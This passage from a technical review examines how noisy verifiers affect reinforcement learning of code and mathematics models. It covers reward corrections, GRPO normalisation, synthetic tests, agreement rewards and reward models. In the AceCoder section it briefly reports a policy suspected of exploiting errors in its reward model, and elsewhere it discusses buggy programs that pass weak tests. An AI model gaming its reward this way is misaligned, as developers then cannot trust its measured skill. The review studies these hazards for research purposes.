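A developer who knows how often a test suite gives wrong results, but can't repair it, can adjust the training objective so that random errors cancel on average. Two such corrections exist, and both raised scores in their developers' experiments. But GRPO's normalization removes the effect of the simplest one. When every problem has the same error rates, any effect that remains is mostly on the size of the updates. A correction could do more when the rates differ between problems, but those rates are hard to measure for synthetic tests.

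### The backward correction

Let r* be the reward that a program deserves, 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, and let r be the reward that the verifier gives. With random errors, the average of r is 1 − FNR for a correct program and FPR for an incorrect one. Since 1 − FNR equals FPR + J, one equation covers both cases:

E[r] = FPR + J · r*

Solving for r* gives the backward correction, which subtracts the FPR from the observed reward and divides by J:

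r̂ = (r − FPR) / J

With an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0.2, J is 0.7. An accepted program then gets 0.9/0.7 = 1.29 instead of 1, and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7 = −0.14 instead of 0. The averages come out right:

- correct program: 0.8 × 1.29 + 0.2 × (−0.14) = 1
- incorrect program: 0.1 × 1.29 + 0.9 × (−0.14) = 0

Any single corrected reward is still wrong, and its variance grows as J shrinks. The variance is FNR(1 − FNR)/J² for a correct program and FPR(1 − FPR)/J² for an incorrect one.

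| FPR | FNR | J | Reward if accepted | Reward if rejected | Variance for a correct program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 1.29 | −0.14 | 0.33 |
| 30% | 40% | 0.3 | 2.33 | −1.00 | 2.67 |
| 40% | 50% | 0.1 | 6.00 | −4.00 | 25 |

In the last row, the reward for a correct program has a standard deviation of 5, while the average rewards for correct and incorrect programs differ by only 1. The correction removes the bias but can't recover the information lost to the errors.

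In 2018, Wang and colleagues used this formula in reinforcement learning, adapting a method for training classifiers on mislabeled data. They proved that the variance is at most 4/J² when true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and suggested mixing corrected and uncorrected rewards to reduce it. On five Atari games, the correction raised PPO's average score by 84.6 percent when the error rate was 10 percent and by 80.8 percent when it was 30 percent.

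The correction matters more in games than in programming problems. An agent in a game can collect a reward at every step, so wrongly granted rewards add up and can favor longer games. A program gets only one reward, so a false-positive rate that is the same for every incorrect program can't favor long programs in this way.

Wang and colleagues estimated the error rates by repeatedly observing the reward for the same action in the same state. This works if errors are independent and the true reward is fixed, but it fails for the persistent errors of an ordinary test suite, which recur each time the same program is tested.

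### The forward correction

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives the backward correction for language models and adds a forward correction that needs only the false negative rate. The forward correction changes the weight of each program in the update so that the average update points in the same direction as it would with perfect verdicts, without trying to recover the true reward.

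One set of weights that does this is FNR for an accepted program and −(1 − FNR) for a rejected one. The average weights are then:

- correct program: (1 − FNR) · FNR − FNR · (1 − FNR) = 0
- incorrect program: FPR · FNR − (1 − FPR)(1 − FNR) = −J

Incorrect programs become less likely, and the probability they lose goes to correct ones. The FPR affects only the size of the average update. With an FNR of 0.2, the weights are +0.2 and −0.8. The weights never exceed 1 in size, even when J is close to zero. The backward correction has no such limit, which may be why Cai and colleagues found the forward version more stable under heavy noise.

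These weights are the ordinary reward minus a constant, 1 − FNR. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the average policy gradient, so the gradient from the uncorrected reward already points in the right direction on average when errors are random. GRPO also subtracts the group's mean, which removes any constant, so the weights have an effect only if they are applied after that step.

To estimate the FNR during training, Cai and colleagues had a small language model recheck answers that a rule-based verifier had rejected. Suppose the verifier accepts 50 answers and rejects 50, and the recheck finds that 5 of the rejected answers are correct. If all the accepted answers are correct, the FNR is 5/55, or 9 percent. That assumption is reasonable for mathematics. Gupta and Joshi report, from the same study, that a rule-based verifier produced 10.4 percent false negatives and no false positives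 on MATH-500. The assumption fails for code when weak tests accept wrong programs. If 20 of the 50 accepted programs were wrong, the true FNR would be 5/35, or 14 percent.

Cai and colleagues report that both corrections beat uncorrected training on mathematics and that adding the recheck improved results further. Their experiments did not cover code.

### Why GRPO cancels the backward correction

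The backward correction subtracts one constant from every reward and divides the result by another. GRPO's normalization undoes both steps, because subtracting the group's mean removes the shift and dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the scaling.

In a group of eight programs with three accepted, uncorrected rewards of 1 and 0 give advantages of +1.29 and −0.77. The correction changes the rewards to 1.29 and −0.14, with a mean of 0.39 and a standard deviation of 0.69. The accepted programs still get an advantage of (1.29 − 0.39)/0.69 = 1.29, and the rejected ones still get −0.77. The correction leaves the advantages unchanged for any estimated error rates that give a positive J, even if the estimates are badly wrong.

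*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) points out this cancellation and proposes two ways around it. The first uses Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The second keeps the division but replaces the standard deviation of the noisy rewards with an estimate of what it would be if every verdict were correct.

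The algorithm has two stages. Before training, it estimates the rates:

1. Set aside 20 percent of the dataset, with known correct answers.
2. Corrupt half of these answers, by changing numbers in mathematics or inserting bugs in code.
3. Run the verifier on all of them. The share of corrupted answers that it accepts is the FPR, and the share of correct ones that it rejects is the FNR.

Then, for each problem in training, it does the following:

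1. Sample a group of responses and get the verifier's rewards.
2. Apply the backward correction to each reward.
3. Subtract the group's mean.
4. For GRPO only, divide by √Z, where Z is the estimated variance of the true rewards.
5. Update the policy, with a KL penalty.

To find Z, the algorithm takes the variance of the corrected rewards and subtracts the part that random errors should have added:

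Z = Var(r̂) − [r̄ · FNR(1 − FNR) + (1 − r̄) · FPR(1 − FPR)] / J²

Here r̄ is the mean corrected reward, which estimates the policy's success rate on the problem. The formula is correct on average, but El Mansouri and colleagues used groups of only five, so a single estimate can be far off. The table shows the resulting advantages for an FPR of 10 percent and an FNR of 20 percent.

| Accepted | Accepted programs, uncorrected / corrected | Rejected programs, uncorrected / corrected |
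|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | +1.79 / +2.53 | −0.45 / −0.63 |
| 2 of 5 | +1.10 / +1.41 | −0.73 / −0.94 |
| 3 of 5 | +0.73 / +1.00 | −1.10 / −1.50 |
| 4 of 5 | +0.45 / +1.00 | −1.79 / −4.00 |

In the last row, where the policy always solves the task, the verifier still rejects exactly one program in 41 percent of groups. The algorithm then estimates that the programs hardly differ in quality, so it divides by a small number and more than doubles the penalty on a correct program. At higher error rates, Z can be negative. The algorithm then substitutes a positive constant, and if that constant is small, the advantages become very large.

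The formula for Z also assumes that errors within a group are independent. This may not hold, since Xin found that in mathematics, errors cluster by question.

### What the correction gained in mathematics and code

El Mansouri and colleagues mostly used Dr. GRPO. They trained for 10 epochs with a KL coefficient of 0.01 and without ratio clipping, which normally limits how far an update can move a response's probability. In their controlled runs on GSM8K, they flipped verdicts independently at known rates. With perfect verdicts, Qwen3-0.6B reached 74.3 percent and Llama-3.2-1B reached 65.7 percent.

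| FPR / FNR | J | Qwen3-0.6B, uncorrected / corrected | Llama-3.2-1B, uncorrected / corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 15% | 0.8 | 71.1 / 71.8 | 60.1 / 70.6 |
| 10% / 20% | 0.7 | 69.4 / 71.2 | 59.8 / 71.0 |
| 20% / 30% | 0.5 | 65.9 / 70.6 | 53.0 / 68.5 |
| 30% / 40% | 0.3 | 62.2 / 68.3 | 50.2 / 54.7 |
| 40% / 50% | 0.1 | 48.4 / 56.3 | 35.0 / 38.5 |

The correction also helped in all six comparisons on MATH, a harder set of problems, with models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. The gains ranged from 0.5 to 6.7 points.

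The next experiments replaced the flipped verdicts with verdicts from reward models, which are language models that score responses. A positive score counted as acceptance. For code, the policies trained on APPS, a collection of competitive programming problems. The reward model scored each program from its text, without running it, and the experiments used real tests only for the final evaluation.

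| Task and policy | Reward model | Estimated FPR / FNR | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 22% / 32% | 72.61 | 74.88 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B-RM | 2% / 39% | 70.90 | 73.20 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 22% / 32% | 63.98 | 68.50 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B-RM | 2% / 39% | 52.52 | 59.21 |
| APPS, Qwen3-0.6B | RM-Mistral-7B | 53% / 23% | 9.01 | 10.50 |
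| APPS, Llama-3.2-1B | RM-Mistral-7B | 53% / 23% | 8.55 | 8.68 |

The gains on code are much smaller than those on mathematics. The Llama model solved about five more of the 3,765 test problems with the correction, and the Qwen model about 56 more. Neither result provides much evidence about test suites, whose errors differ from those of a model that only reads the code.

Each score appears to come from a single run, and other runs in the same paper show how much chance can affect the scores. El Mansouri and colleagues also tried the backward correction with GRPO without adjusting the standard deviation. According to their algebra, this version leaves every advantage unchanged, so it should match uncorrected training.

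| Errors on GSM8K, Qwen3-0.6B | Uncorrected | Backward correction only | With adjusted standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, FPR 20%, FNR 10% | 75.73 | 75.44 | 77.88 |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 76.47 | 72.82 | 79.12 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 72.37 | 73.13 | 75.18 |

The first two columns describe equivalent training, so the 3.65-point gap between them in the second row must come from chance or a detail of the software. The middle column therefore doesn't support El Mansouri and colleagues' claim that correcting only the rewards does harm. The gap is also larger than any gain in the last column.

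With Dr. GRPO, the corrected run scored higher in all 22 comparisons, and that consistency is better evidence that the correction helps than the size of any one gain. However, Llama-3.2-1B did about five points better with corrected noisy verdicts than with perfect ones. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as regularization. Another possible explanation is that the run with perfect verdicts was unusually poor, since the corrected rewards match the perfect ones on average and are noisier.

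### When every problem has the same error rates

El Mansouri and colleagues used one FPR and one FNR for the whole dataset. In Dr. GRPO, subtracting the group's mean reward then cancels the subtracted FPR, so the correction only multiplies every advantage by 1/J. Multiplying the uncorrected rewards by 1/J would produce an identical run. A developer could therefore get the same benefit by tuning the size of the reward, without knowing either error rate.

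Much of that change in size never reaches the weights, because these experiments used AdamW, which scales gradients in a way that cancels a constant factor. They also capped the size of the whole gradient, which further limits large updates. Ratio clipping doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards, because it is based on how far a response's probability has moved.

The KL penalty is different, because the correction enlarges the rewards but not the penalty. With Adam, this has nearly the same effect as keeping the original rewards and multiplying the penalty's coefficient by J. At a J of 0.1, the coefficient of 0.01 becomes 0.001. The correction can therefore undo the damage from errors when a penalty holds the policy back. In the earlier example, a policy that would have reached 68 percent with perfect verdicts settled at 47 percent when the FPR and FNR were both 25 percent. Reducing the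 penalty to a little less than half its strength would also bring the policy back to 68 percent.

A weaker penalty doesn't easily explain all the results, though. El Mansouri and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B for only 50 steps with several kinds of ratio clipping. The correction added 2.2 to 7.7 points with no clipping and with two standard clipping settings, but its effect ranged from −1.2 to +1.1 points with very tight clipping. The penalty is zero at the start of training, when the policy is identical to the reference model, so it should still have been weak after 50 steps. Uncorrected runs with other learning rates and penalties would show whether the gains depend on the correction at all, but the paper reports none.

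If GRPO used an exact standard deviation, errors would still shrink its updates by different amounts on different problems. With an FPR of 10 percent and an FNR of 20 percent, the average update is 70 percent of the size it would have without errors on a problem the policy solves half the time, 45 percent on one it solves 5 percent of the time, and 36 percent on one it solves 95 percent of the time. The full correction restores the balance between these problems, which Adam can't do.

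Correcting the objective may gain little on short programming problems. Plesner and colleagues tested a grid of 25 error-rate settings on MBPP, in which the expected advantages shrink to J times their clean size. In the ten settings with a J of at least 0.55, the best scores averaged 0.897, compared with 0.900 for clean training, so even a perfect correction could hardly have improved them. But these errors affected whole groups at once, which is the least damaging pattern.

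### When error rates differ between problems

If one problem's tests have a J of 0.9 and another's have a J of 0.3, the first problem has three times as much influence on training under uncorrected Dr. GRPO, other things being equal. Adam can't remove this imbalance, because both problems update the same model weights. A correction using separate error rates for each problem would multiply the advantages by about 1.1 on the first and 3.3 on the second, giving them equal influence on average.

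Correcting for known error rates is desirable if errors would otherwise make the policy neglect an important kind of problem. But the correction also amplifies the least reliable test verdicts the most. A developer who only wants fast learning might do better to give problems with poor tests less weight.

Measuring the error rates for each problem would take many labeled programs. El Mansouri and colleagues prove a bound on how many are enough to guarantee a given accuracy. Under their bound, estimating a J of 0.7 to within 10 percent with 95 percent confidence takes about 1,800 correct and 1,800 incorrect programs. The bound is cautious, so fewer programs may be enough, but a developer with even a small fraction of that number for each problem could use them to find and repair the faulty tests instead.

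The choice of incorrect programs matters too, because bugs inserted into correct solutions may be easier or harder to catch than the policy's own mistakes. The FPR can also drift during training.

Correcting for an average error rate works especially poorly with synthetic tests. In the earlier example of twenty tests, each with a 5 percent chance of being wrong, J averaged 0.36 under an all-pass reward. A correction based on that average would multiply every advantage by 2.8. But on 36 percent of the problems, the verdicts were nearly perfect and needed no correction. On the rest, every program failed, so the advantages were all zero and multiplying them would have no effect.

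Even exact error rates for each problem don't help with a recurring bug. Suppose a tenth of incorrect programs share one bug that always passes, and the FNR is 20 percent. The correction gives incorrect programs an average reward of zero, but those with the bug always receive 1.29 and the others receive −0.14. Removing the incentive for that bug requires information about individual programs, such as the results of the audits that Moya and colleagues use.

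### Wrong answers from the model's own mistakes

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* tested the forward correction on errors of this kind. The confirmed wrong labels mentioned earlier were mistakes that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had made on 12,769 mathematics questions. Zhu and Kang trained the same model on these labels, which rewarded it for repeating its own mistakes.

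A model trained with wrong labels on every question scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct labels, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, another mathematics competition. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Its training reward was still more than twice as high as with correct labels, because the wrong labels were answers it already tended to give. When allowed several attempts per question, it solved up to 6.1 percent fewer questions than the untrained model.

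With half the labels wrong, the forward correction and four other newer algorithms did no better than GRPO, even though Zhu and Kang gave the forward correction the true noise rate. All five scored at least three points below training on clean labels. They used no KL penalty in these runs, so there was no penalty for a larger reward to offset.

A single error rate for such a dataset doesn't describe any individual question in it. When a question's label is correct, the verifier makes almost no errors. When the label is wrong, the verifier rejects every correct answer and accepts only the wrong answer that matches the label. Suppose the policy answers a mislabeled question correctly 40 percent of the time, gives the labeled answer 20 percent of the time and makes other mistakes 40 percent of the time. The FNR is then 100 percent, the FPR is one third, and J is −1/3. A correction that assumes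 a positive J still reinforces the labeled answer. A backward correction with the right rates for this question would give the labeled answer a reward of −2 and every other answer a reward of 1, so it would discourage the labeled answer but reward the other mistakes as much as the correct answer.

Naturally occurring errors gave a similar result on a task closer to programming, translating questions into SQL queries. The reward depended on whether the model's query returned the same result as a reference query, so a faulty reference acted much like a wrong expected output. Zhu and Kang checked 600 training examples from the BIRD dataset by hand and corrected 372 of them. They trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on both the original and the corrected versions.

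With GRPO, the models trained on the original examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 percent below those trained on the corrected ones. With the forward correction and an assumed error rate of 62 percent, the gap was 5.1 to 16.3 percent. For GPT-OSS-120B, the correction made the result clearly worse. Zhu and Kang did not test the method of El Mansouri and colleagues, but it has the same weakness because it also applies one pair of error rates to the whole dataset.

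## Do noisy synthetic tests still beat having no tests?

Noisy synthetic tests are sometimes better than no tests. Several Qwen models improved when trained on tests from a good test writer, in one case by about as much as with ground-truth tests (those that come with a dataset). But when models trained on tests they had written, without first learning to write better ones, their average scores fell below those of the untrained models. Synthetic tests are noisier than most of the tests in the previous section because a language model writes the expected outputs as well as the inputs.

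### What "no tests" can mean

A developer without reliable tests has at least four alternatives:

- **No further training:** use the model as it is.
- **An uninformative reward:** reward programs at random, or only for their format, such as putting the code in a marked block.
- **Agreement:** reward programs that behave like most of the others the policy wrote for the same problem.
- **A reward model:** have a language model read each program and score it without running it.

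Comparing the trained model with the untrained one shows whether training helped, but a comparison with training on an uninformative reward is needed to show whether the test results contributed anything. Agreement-based rewards and reward models are harder baselines to beat because they carry some information about correctness.

### Why a gain over the untrained model is weak evidence

According to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), Shao and colleagues found in 2025 that models such as Qwen2.5-Math improved substantially even with random or incorrect rewards. Wu and colleagues took three rewards from this work: the random and reversed rewards described earlier, and one for matching the model's most common wrong answer.

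One explanation, described earlier, is that the model memorized benchmark problems. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) gives another, which doesn't depend on the model having seen the problems. With random rewards and clipping, updates mainly change the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its answers are. Suppose a policy gives the correct answer 40 percent of the time and each of three wrong answers 20 percent of the time. If training makes it favor its most common answer, accuracy rises even though the rewards contained no information about which answer was correct.

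Two of the code experiments described earlier included a random reward. With that reward, Qwen3 8B still made more than a quarter of its usual gain in Plesner and colleagues' experiment, but Qwen2.5-3B made less than a tenth of its usual gain in *Rate or Fate?*. Because these results differ so much, each experiment needs its own random-reward control.

Neither experiment used synthetic tests. The training experiments with synthetic tests described below report no run with a random or format-only reward, so the size of their gains is weak evidence of how much the model learned from the tests.

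### When noisy tests rank correct code first

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, derived a condition for noisy tests to be useful. Their method, CURE, trains one model to write both programs and tests. The condition concerns one correct program and one wrong program, each scored by the number of tests it passes. It uses three probabilities:

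- **u**, the chance that a test is right
- **a**, the chance that the wrong program passes a right test
- **b**, the chance that the wrong program passes a wrong test

The correct program passes every right test and fails every wrong one. It therefore gains a point on the wrong program when a test is right and the wrong program fails it, which has a probability of u(1 − a). It loses a point when a test is wrong and the wrong program passes it, which has a probability of (1 − u)b. Its average lead per test is:

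μ = u(1 − a) − (1 − u)b

If μ is positive, the lead tends to grow as the number of tests increases. The chance that the correct program scores higher approaches 100 percent when μ is positive and zero when it is negative. A large number of tests is therefore useful exactly when u(1 − a) > (1 − u)b.

Suppose half the tests are wrong and a wrong program passes 40 percent of the right ones, so u is 0.5 and a is 0.4. The result then depends on b:

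| b | Chance of gaining a point | Chance of losing a point | μ | Correct program scores higher with 16 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.05 | +0.25 | about 95% |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.05 | about 34% |

With 1,000 tests, the figure in the second row falls to about 2 percent.

Tests that are wrong half the time can still rank programs well if wrong programs usually fail the wrong tests too. This is likely when the mistakes in the programs and the tests are unrelated, because there are many ways to get an output wrong. It is much less likely when the same model writes both. For example, if a problem asks for the numbers strictly between two limits and the model always includes the limits, its wrong programs will pass its wrong tests.

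Wang and colleagues measured a and b while training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. After 100 steps, wrong programs passed 36.5 percent of right tests and 9.1 percent of wrong ones. At those rates, μ is positive as long as more than about an eighth of the tests are right. But these rates are averages, and b can be much higher for a particular common bug. The derivation also assumes that tests are independent, so it doesn't cover cases where many tests share the same mistake.

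The condition is about pass counts, so it applies to pass-rate rewards but not to all-pass rewards, where a single wrong test is enough to fail the correct program.

*Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter condition, u(1 − a) > 1 − u, which doesn't depend on b. This amounts to assuming that the wrong program passes every wrong test. If a is 0.4, more than 62.5 percent of the tests must be right.

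Their experiments show that when tests are used to select one of 16 finished programs, the success rate depends heavily on the model that wrote the tests. On the TACO dataset, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B solved 5.6 percent of problems on the first attempt. Selecting programs with its own tests raised this to only 5.8 percent, while selecting them with a reward model raised it to 12.7 percent. After reinforcement learning on both programming and test writing, the model solved 12.3 percent on the first attempt, 20.5 percent with its own tests and 15.7 percent with the reward model. This training relied on ground truth, because it checked the generated tests against reference solutions, and it never used those tests to reward programs.

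### Learning from a trained test writer

Wang and colleagues used generated tests as the reward. They first used a method called CURE to train a model to write tests, using 4,500 problems from CodeContests. For each problem, the model wrote 16 programs and 16 tests, and ground-truth tests determined which programs were correct. A generated test that accepted all the correct programs earned a point for each wrong program it rejected. A test that rejected any correct program lost a point for each wrong program it accepted.

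This training raised the share of Qwen3-4B's CodeContests tests that were correct from 43.6 to 72.2 percent. Wang and colleagues then used the resulting ReasonFlux-Coder-4B to write tests for training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. After 150 steps, the 14B model had improved about as much as one trained on ground-truth tests, both in first-attempt accuracy and in selecting a correct program from 16. Wang and colleagues show both results in a figure, without exact scores.

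They call this label-free reinforcement learning because the second stage used no ground-truth tests. But the test writer had already learned from such tests. Though smaller than the policy, it was also much better at programming, solving 54.6 percent of CodeContests problems on the first attempt, compared with 25.6 percent for the untrained policy. It was less likely to make the same mistakes as the policy, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can improve by learning from its own noisy tests.

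The similar results with generated and ground-truth tests don't prove that the generated tests were nearly as informative. If most of the improvement came from abilities the policy already had, almost any reward might have brought them out and led to similar results.

### Learning from the policy's own tests

*ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can learn from tests that it writes itself. For each problem, the model writes eight programs and eight sets of tests. A rule called a selector then uses the results of running the programs on the tests to pick a group of programs that are probably correct. These programs get a reward of 1, and the others get 0.

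Fan and colleagues compared several selectors. The simplest, MaxPass, picks the programs that pass the most tests. CodeT groups programs with identical test results and looks for a large group that passes many tests. B4 uses Bayesian statistics and assumes, among other things, that wrong programs rarely pass wrong tests, which is the same as assuming a low b.

The policy also learns to write tests. It earns a reward when a test accepts one of the selected programs, and another when the test rejects altered copies of that program. The second reward discourages tests that accept everything.

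Fan and colleagues trained three models for 150 steps on problems from APPS. They also trained each model on its own tests without teaching it to write better ones. In one version the tests stayed fixed, and in the other the model wrote new tests throughout training. The table gives the average of six scores on programming benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct |
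|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0 | 30.4 | 34.7 |
| Own tests, fixed | 17.1 | 29.6 | 31.1 |
| Own tests, new throughout | 16.6 | 30.3 | 32.9 |
| ZeroCoder without labels, four selector settings | 18.8 to 20.2 | 33.5 to 34.6 | 35.1 to 39.8 |
| ZeroCoder with 10 labeled problems | 21.1 | 35.8 | 42.2 |
| Ground-truth solutions and tests | 21.6 | 35.4 | 43.2 |

The best label-free result for the 7B model is a relative gain of 14.5 percent, or about 5 points. With ten labeled problems, the relative gain is 21.6 percent, or 7.5 points.

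Training on the model's own noisy tests without improving them gave a lower average than no training in all six runs, though by only 0.1 points in one of them. For the 7B model, the relative losses were 10.4 percent with fixed tests and 5.2 percent with new ones.

Fan and colleagues suggest that the tests became too weak as the policy improved. The reward rule is another possible cause, because these runs used an all-pass reward while ZeroCoder used a selector. On MBPP, 69.1 percent of the tests written by the untrained 7B model were correct. If errors in these tests were independent, a correct program would pass a set of eight only 5 percent of the time. Both the reward rule and the training of the test writer differ in this comparison, so it can't show which caused the losses.

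The fixed selectors also became less reliable at times during training. Fan and colleagues sampled 300 training problems and measured the share of selected programs that failed the official tests. With these selectors, the share fluctuated and sometimes rose. They call this "selector drift", and it happens because a selector's assumptions about the programs and tests can become false as the policy learns.

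To fix this, Fan and colleagues readjust B4 before every training step. They try 80 combinations of its settings on ten problems with known solutions and tests, and keep the one that most often picks a correct program. The ten problems also provide accurate rewards during training, which could have explained the improvement. To check this, they gave the same ten problems to the fixed selectors. The 7B model then scored between 35.0 and 37.4, compared with 42.2 with the adjusted selector.

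That check also suggests how much chance can affect the results. The 7B model's 14.5 percent gain came from a score of 39.8, reached without any labels under one of B4's two fixed settings. With the same setting and the ten labeled problems, the model scored only 37.1. Accurate rewards on a few problems shouldn't make a policy worse, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance. The 14.5 percent gain is also the best of four label-free results for this model, and the average across all three models was 8.6 percent.

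The runs that used the model's own tests partly substitute for runs with a random reward. They show that 150 steps of training on programming problems don't automatically raise these models' scores. But a harmful reward can offset a benefit that would appear with a random one, so these runs don't show how much of ZeroCoder's gain came from its test results.

### Agreement without expected outputs

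Writing an input is easier than working out the correct output. In *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore had the model write only inputs. For each problem, they ran 16 programs on about ten generated inputs plus the examples in the problem statement. Each program's reward was the share of inputs on which it gave the most common output.

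They call this test-time training because the policy trains on the problems used for its final score, without access to their hidden tests. They also measured whether the gains transferred to three other sets of programming problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Model and training | LiveCodeBench, first attempt | LiveCodeBench, within 16 attempts | Other problems, first attempt |
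|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, none | 26.0 | 34.4 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, agreement with GRPO | 27.8 | 30.9 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, public tests with GRPO | 33.8 | 35.4 | 14.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, agreement with ERPO | 36.7 | 46.3 | 25.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, none | 25.6 | 34.6 | 14.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, agreement with GRPO | 26.3 | 29.1 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, public tests with GRPO | 32.1 | 37.1 | 15.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, agreement with ERPO | 35.1 | 50.9 | 22.9 |

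With GRPO, agreement barely improved first-attempt accuracy and reduced the number of problems solved within 16 attempts. The public tests, which have correct expected outputs but miss many bugs, worked much better. This suggests that a few reliable tests are more useful than agreement on a larger number of inputs. It doesn't show that synthetic tests would also beat agreement, because the public tests weren't synthetic.

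Agreement is a misleading reward for GRPO when many programs share a bug. Among programs that matched the most common output on every input, 44.2 percent of Qwen3-4B's and 51.9 percent of Qwen3-8B's failed the hidden tests. Of each model's programs that matched on at most half the inputs, more than 91 percent failed. Xu and colleagues conclude that low agreement is a more reliable sign of a wrong program than high agreement is of a correct one.

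Most of this difference probably comes from the difficulty of the problems, since about 74 percent of the untrained 4B model's programs were wrong. Full agreement multiplies the baseline odds that a program is correct by about 3.6, and agreement on at most half the inputs divides them by about 4. The two signals are almost equally informative, so high agreement should be more trustworthy on problems that the policy usually solves.

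Their own method, ERPO, ignores the half of each group with the highest agreement and mostly penalizes the other half. It also adds a penalty if entropy rises above a fixed limit, because repeated penalties can make the policy's programs too random. Training with ERPO beat training with public tests on LiveCodeBench and gained far more on the other problems. But the runs with public tests used GRPO, so the advantage may come from the update rule rather than the reward.

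A gain this large should also be compared with a control that penalizes a randomly chosen half of each group, which would show whether the agreement scores mattered. Xu and colleagues used the Qwen3 models in a mode that skips their usual long reasoning. When Wang and colleagues let Qwen3-4B reason at length, it solved 74.5 percent of an older version of LiveCodeBench. ERPO may therefore have led the models to reason more, which they could already do.

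### Reward models trained on synthetic tests

A reward model avoids the need to run tests during reinforcement learning, but developers often use test results to train it. *AceCoder* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared using a reward model with running tests directly, based on the same synthetic tests. GPT-4o-mini rewrote about 124,000 programming problems and wrote an average of 18 tests for each. A stronger coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, then wrote a solution to each problem. Zeng and colleagues removed the tests that this solution failed, then dropped problems with fewer than five remaining tests, which left about 87,000 problems with an average of 16 tests each. A wrong test could remain only if Qwen's solution made the same mistake.

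They also trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on pairs of programs to score the one that passed many more tests higher. They then trained three policies with REINFORCE++, an alternative to GRPO, using either the reward model or an all-pass reward from the tests. The table gives the average of nine benchmark scores.

| Starting model | Before training | Synthetic tests | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
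| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49.6 | 50.9 | 51.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, base | 44.4 | 52.3 | 49.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 55.2 | 55.9 | 55.3 |

The synthetic tests beat the reward model for two of the three starting models, but only one of those differences is larger than one point. When training started from the base model, the reward model lowered the LiveCodeBench score from 28.7 to 25.7. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the policy had learned to exploit errors in the reward model.

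The base model's large gain with synthetic tests is also hard to interpret. Its HumanEval+ score rose from 53.0 to 78.0 in only 80 steps, but its LiveCodeBench score barely changed. The instruction-tuned version scored 86.0 on HumanEval+ before this training. Reinforcement learning may therefore have taught the base model mainly to answer in the expected format, which a format-only reward could also have done. The instruction-tuned model, which had less to gain from learning the format, improved by only 0.7 points on average.

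### Reward models for repository tasks

For repairs to whole software projects, a well-trained reward model performed about as well as tests, and combining the two worked best. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to read the full record of an agent's work, including its final patch, and estimate whether the patch solved the problem. They then used it to train a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active at a time.

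On SWE-bench Verified, the policy solved 54.8 percent of tasks when trained with both the reward model and tests, and 51.8 percent when trained with tests alone. The table gives the percentage solved on four other benchmarks.

| Reward during training | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and reward model | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
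| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Reward model only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Poorly calibrated reward model | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The combined reward is 1 plus the reward model's score if the patch passes the tests, and the score alone if it fails. An agent that doesn't finish gets the score minus 0.5. Because the score is between 0 and 1, a patch that fails can never get a higher reward than one that passes. The reward model can therefore only rank patches with the same test result, and can't correct a wrong result. This ranking provides a learning signal when every patch in a group passes or every patch fails.

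The reward model also depended on tests. Shum and colleagues trained it on about 100,000 records of agents' work, which they labeled as successes or failures by running tests. They removed tasks that no agent had solved, since the tests for those tasks were often too strict, and they expected a large and varied dataset to reduce the effect of the remaining errors. The similar scores with tests and with the reward model therefore show that a model can learn to predict test results well enough to replace tests during reinforcement learning, but not that a developer could have done without tests from the start.

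The poorly calibrated reward model was trained on only 5,000 records and gave much worse results, although it was about as good at selecting the best of several patches. Selection depends only on which patch gets the highest score, while reinforcement learning uses the scores of all of them. Shum and colleagues had earlier compared two reward models that improved selection by 4.7 and 4.5 points. Training improved smoothly with the first but collapsed with the second, which was worse at separating correct patches from wrong ones across the range of scores. Developers therefore can't rely on selection performance to choose between noisy tests and a reward model.
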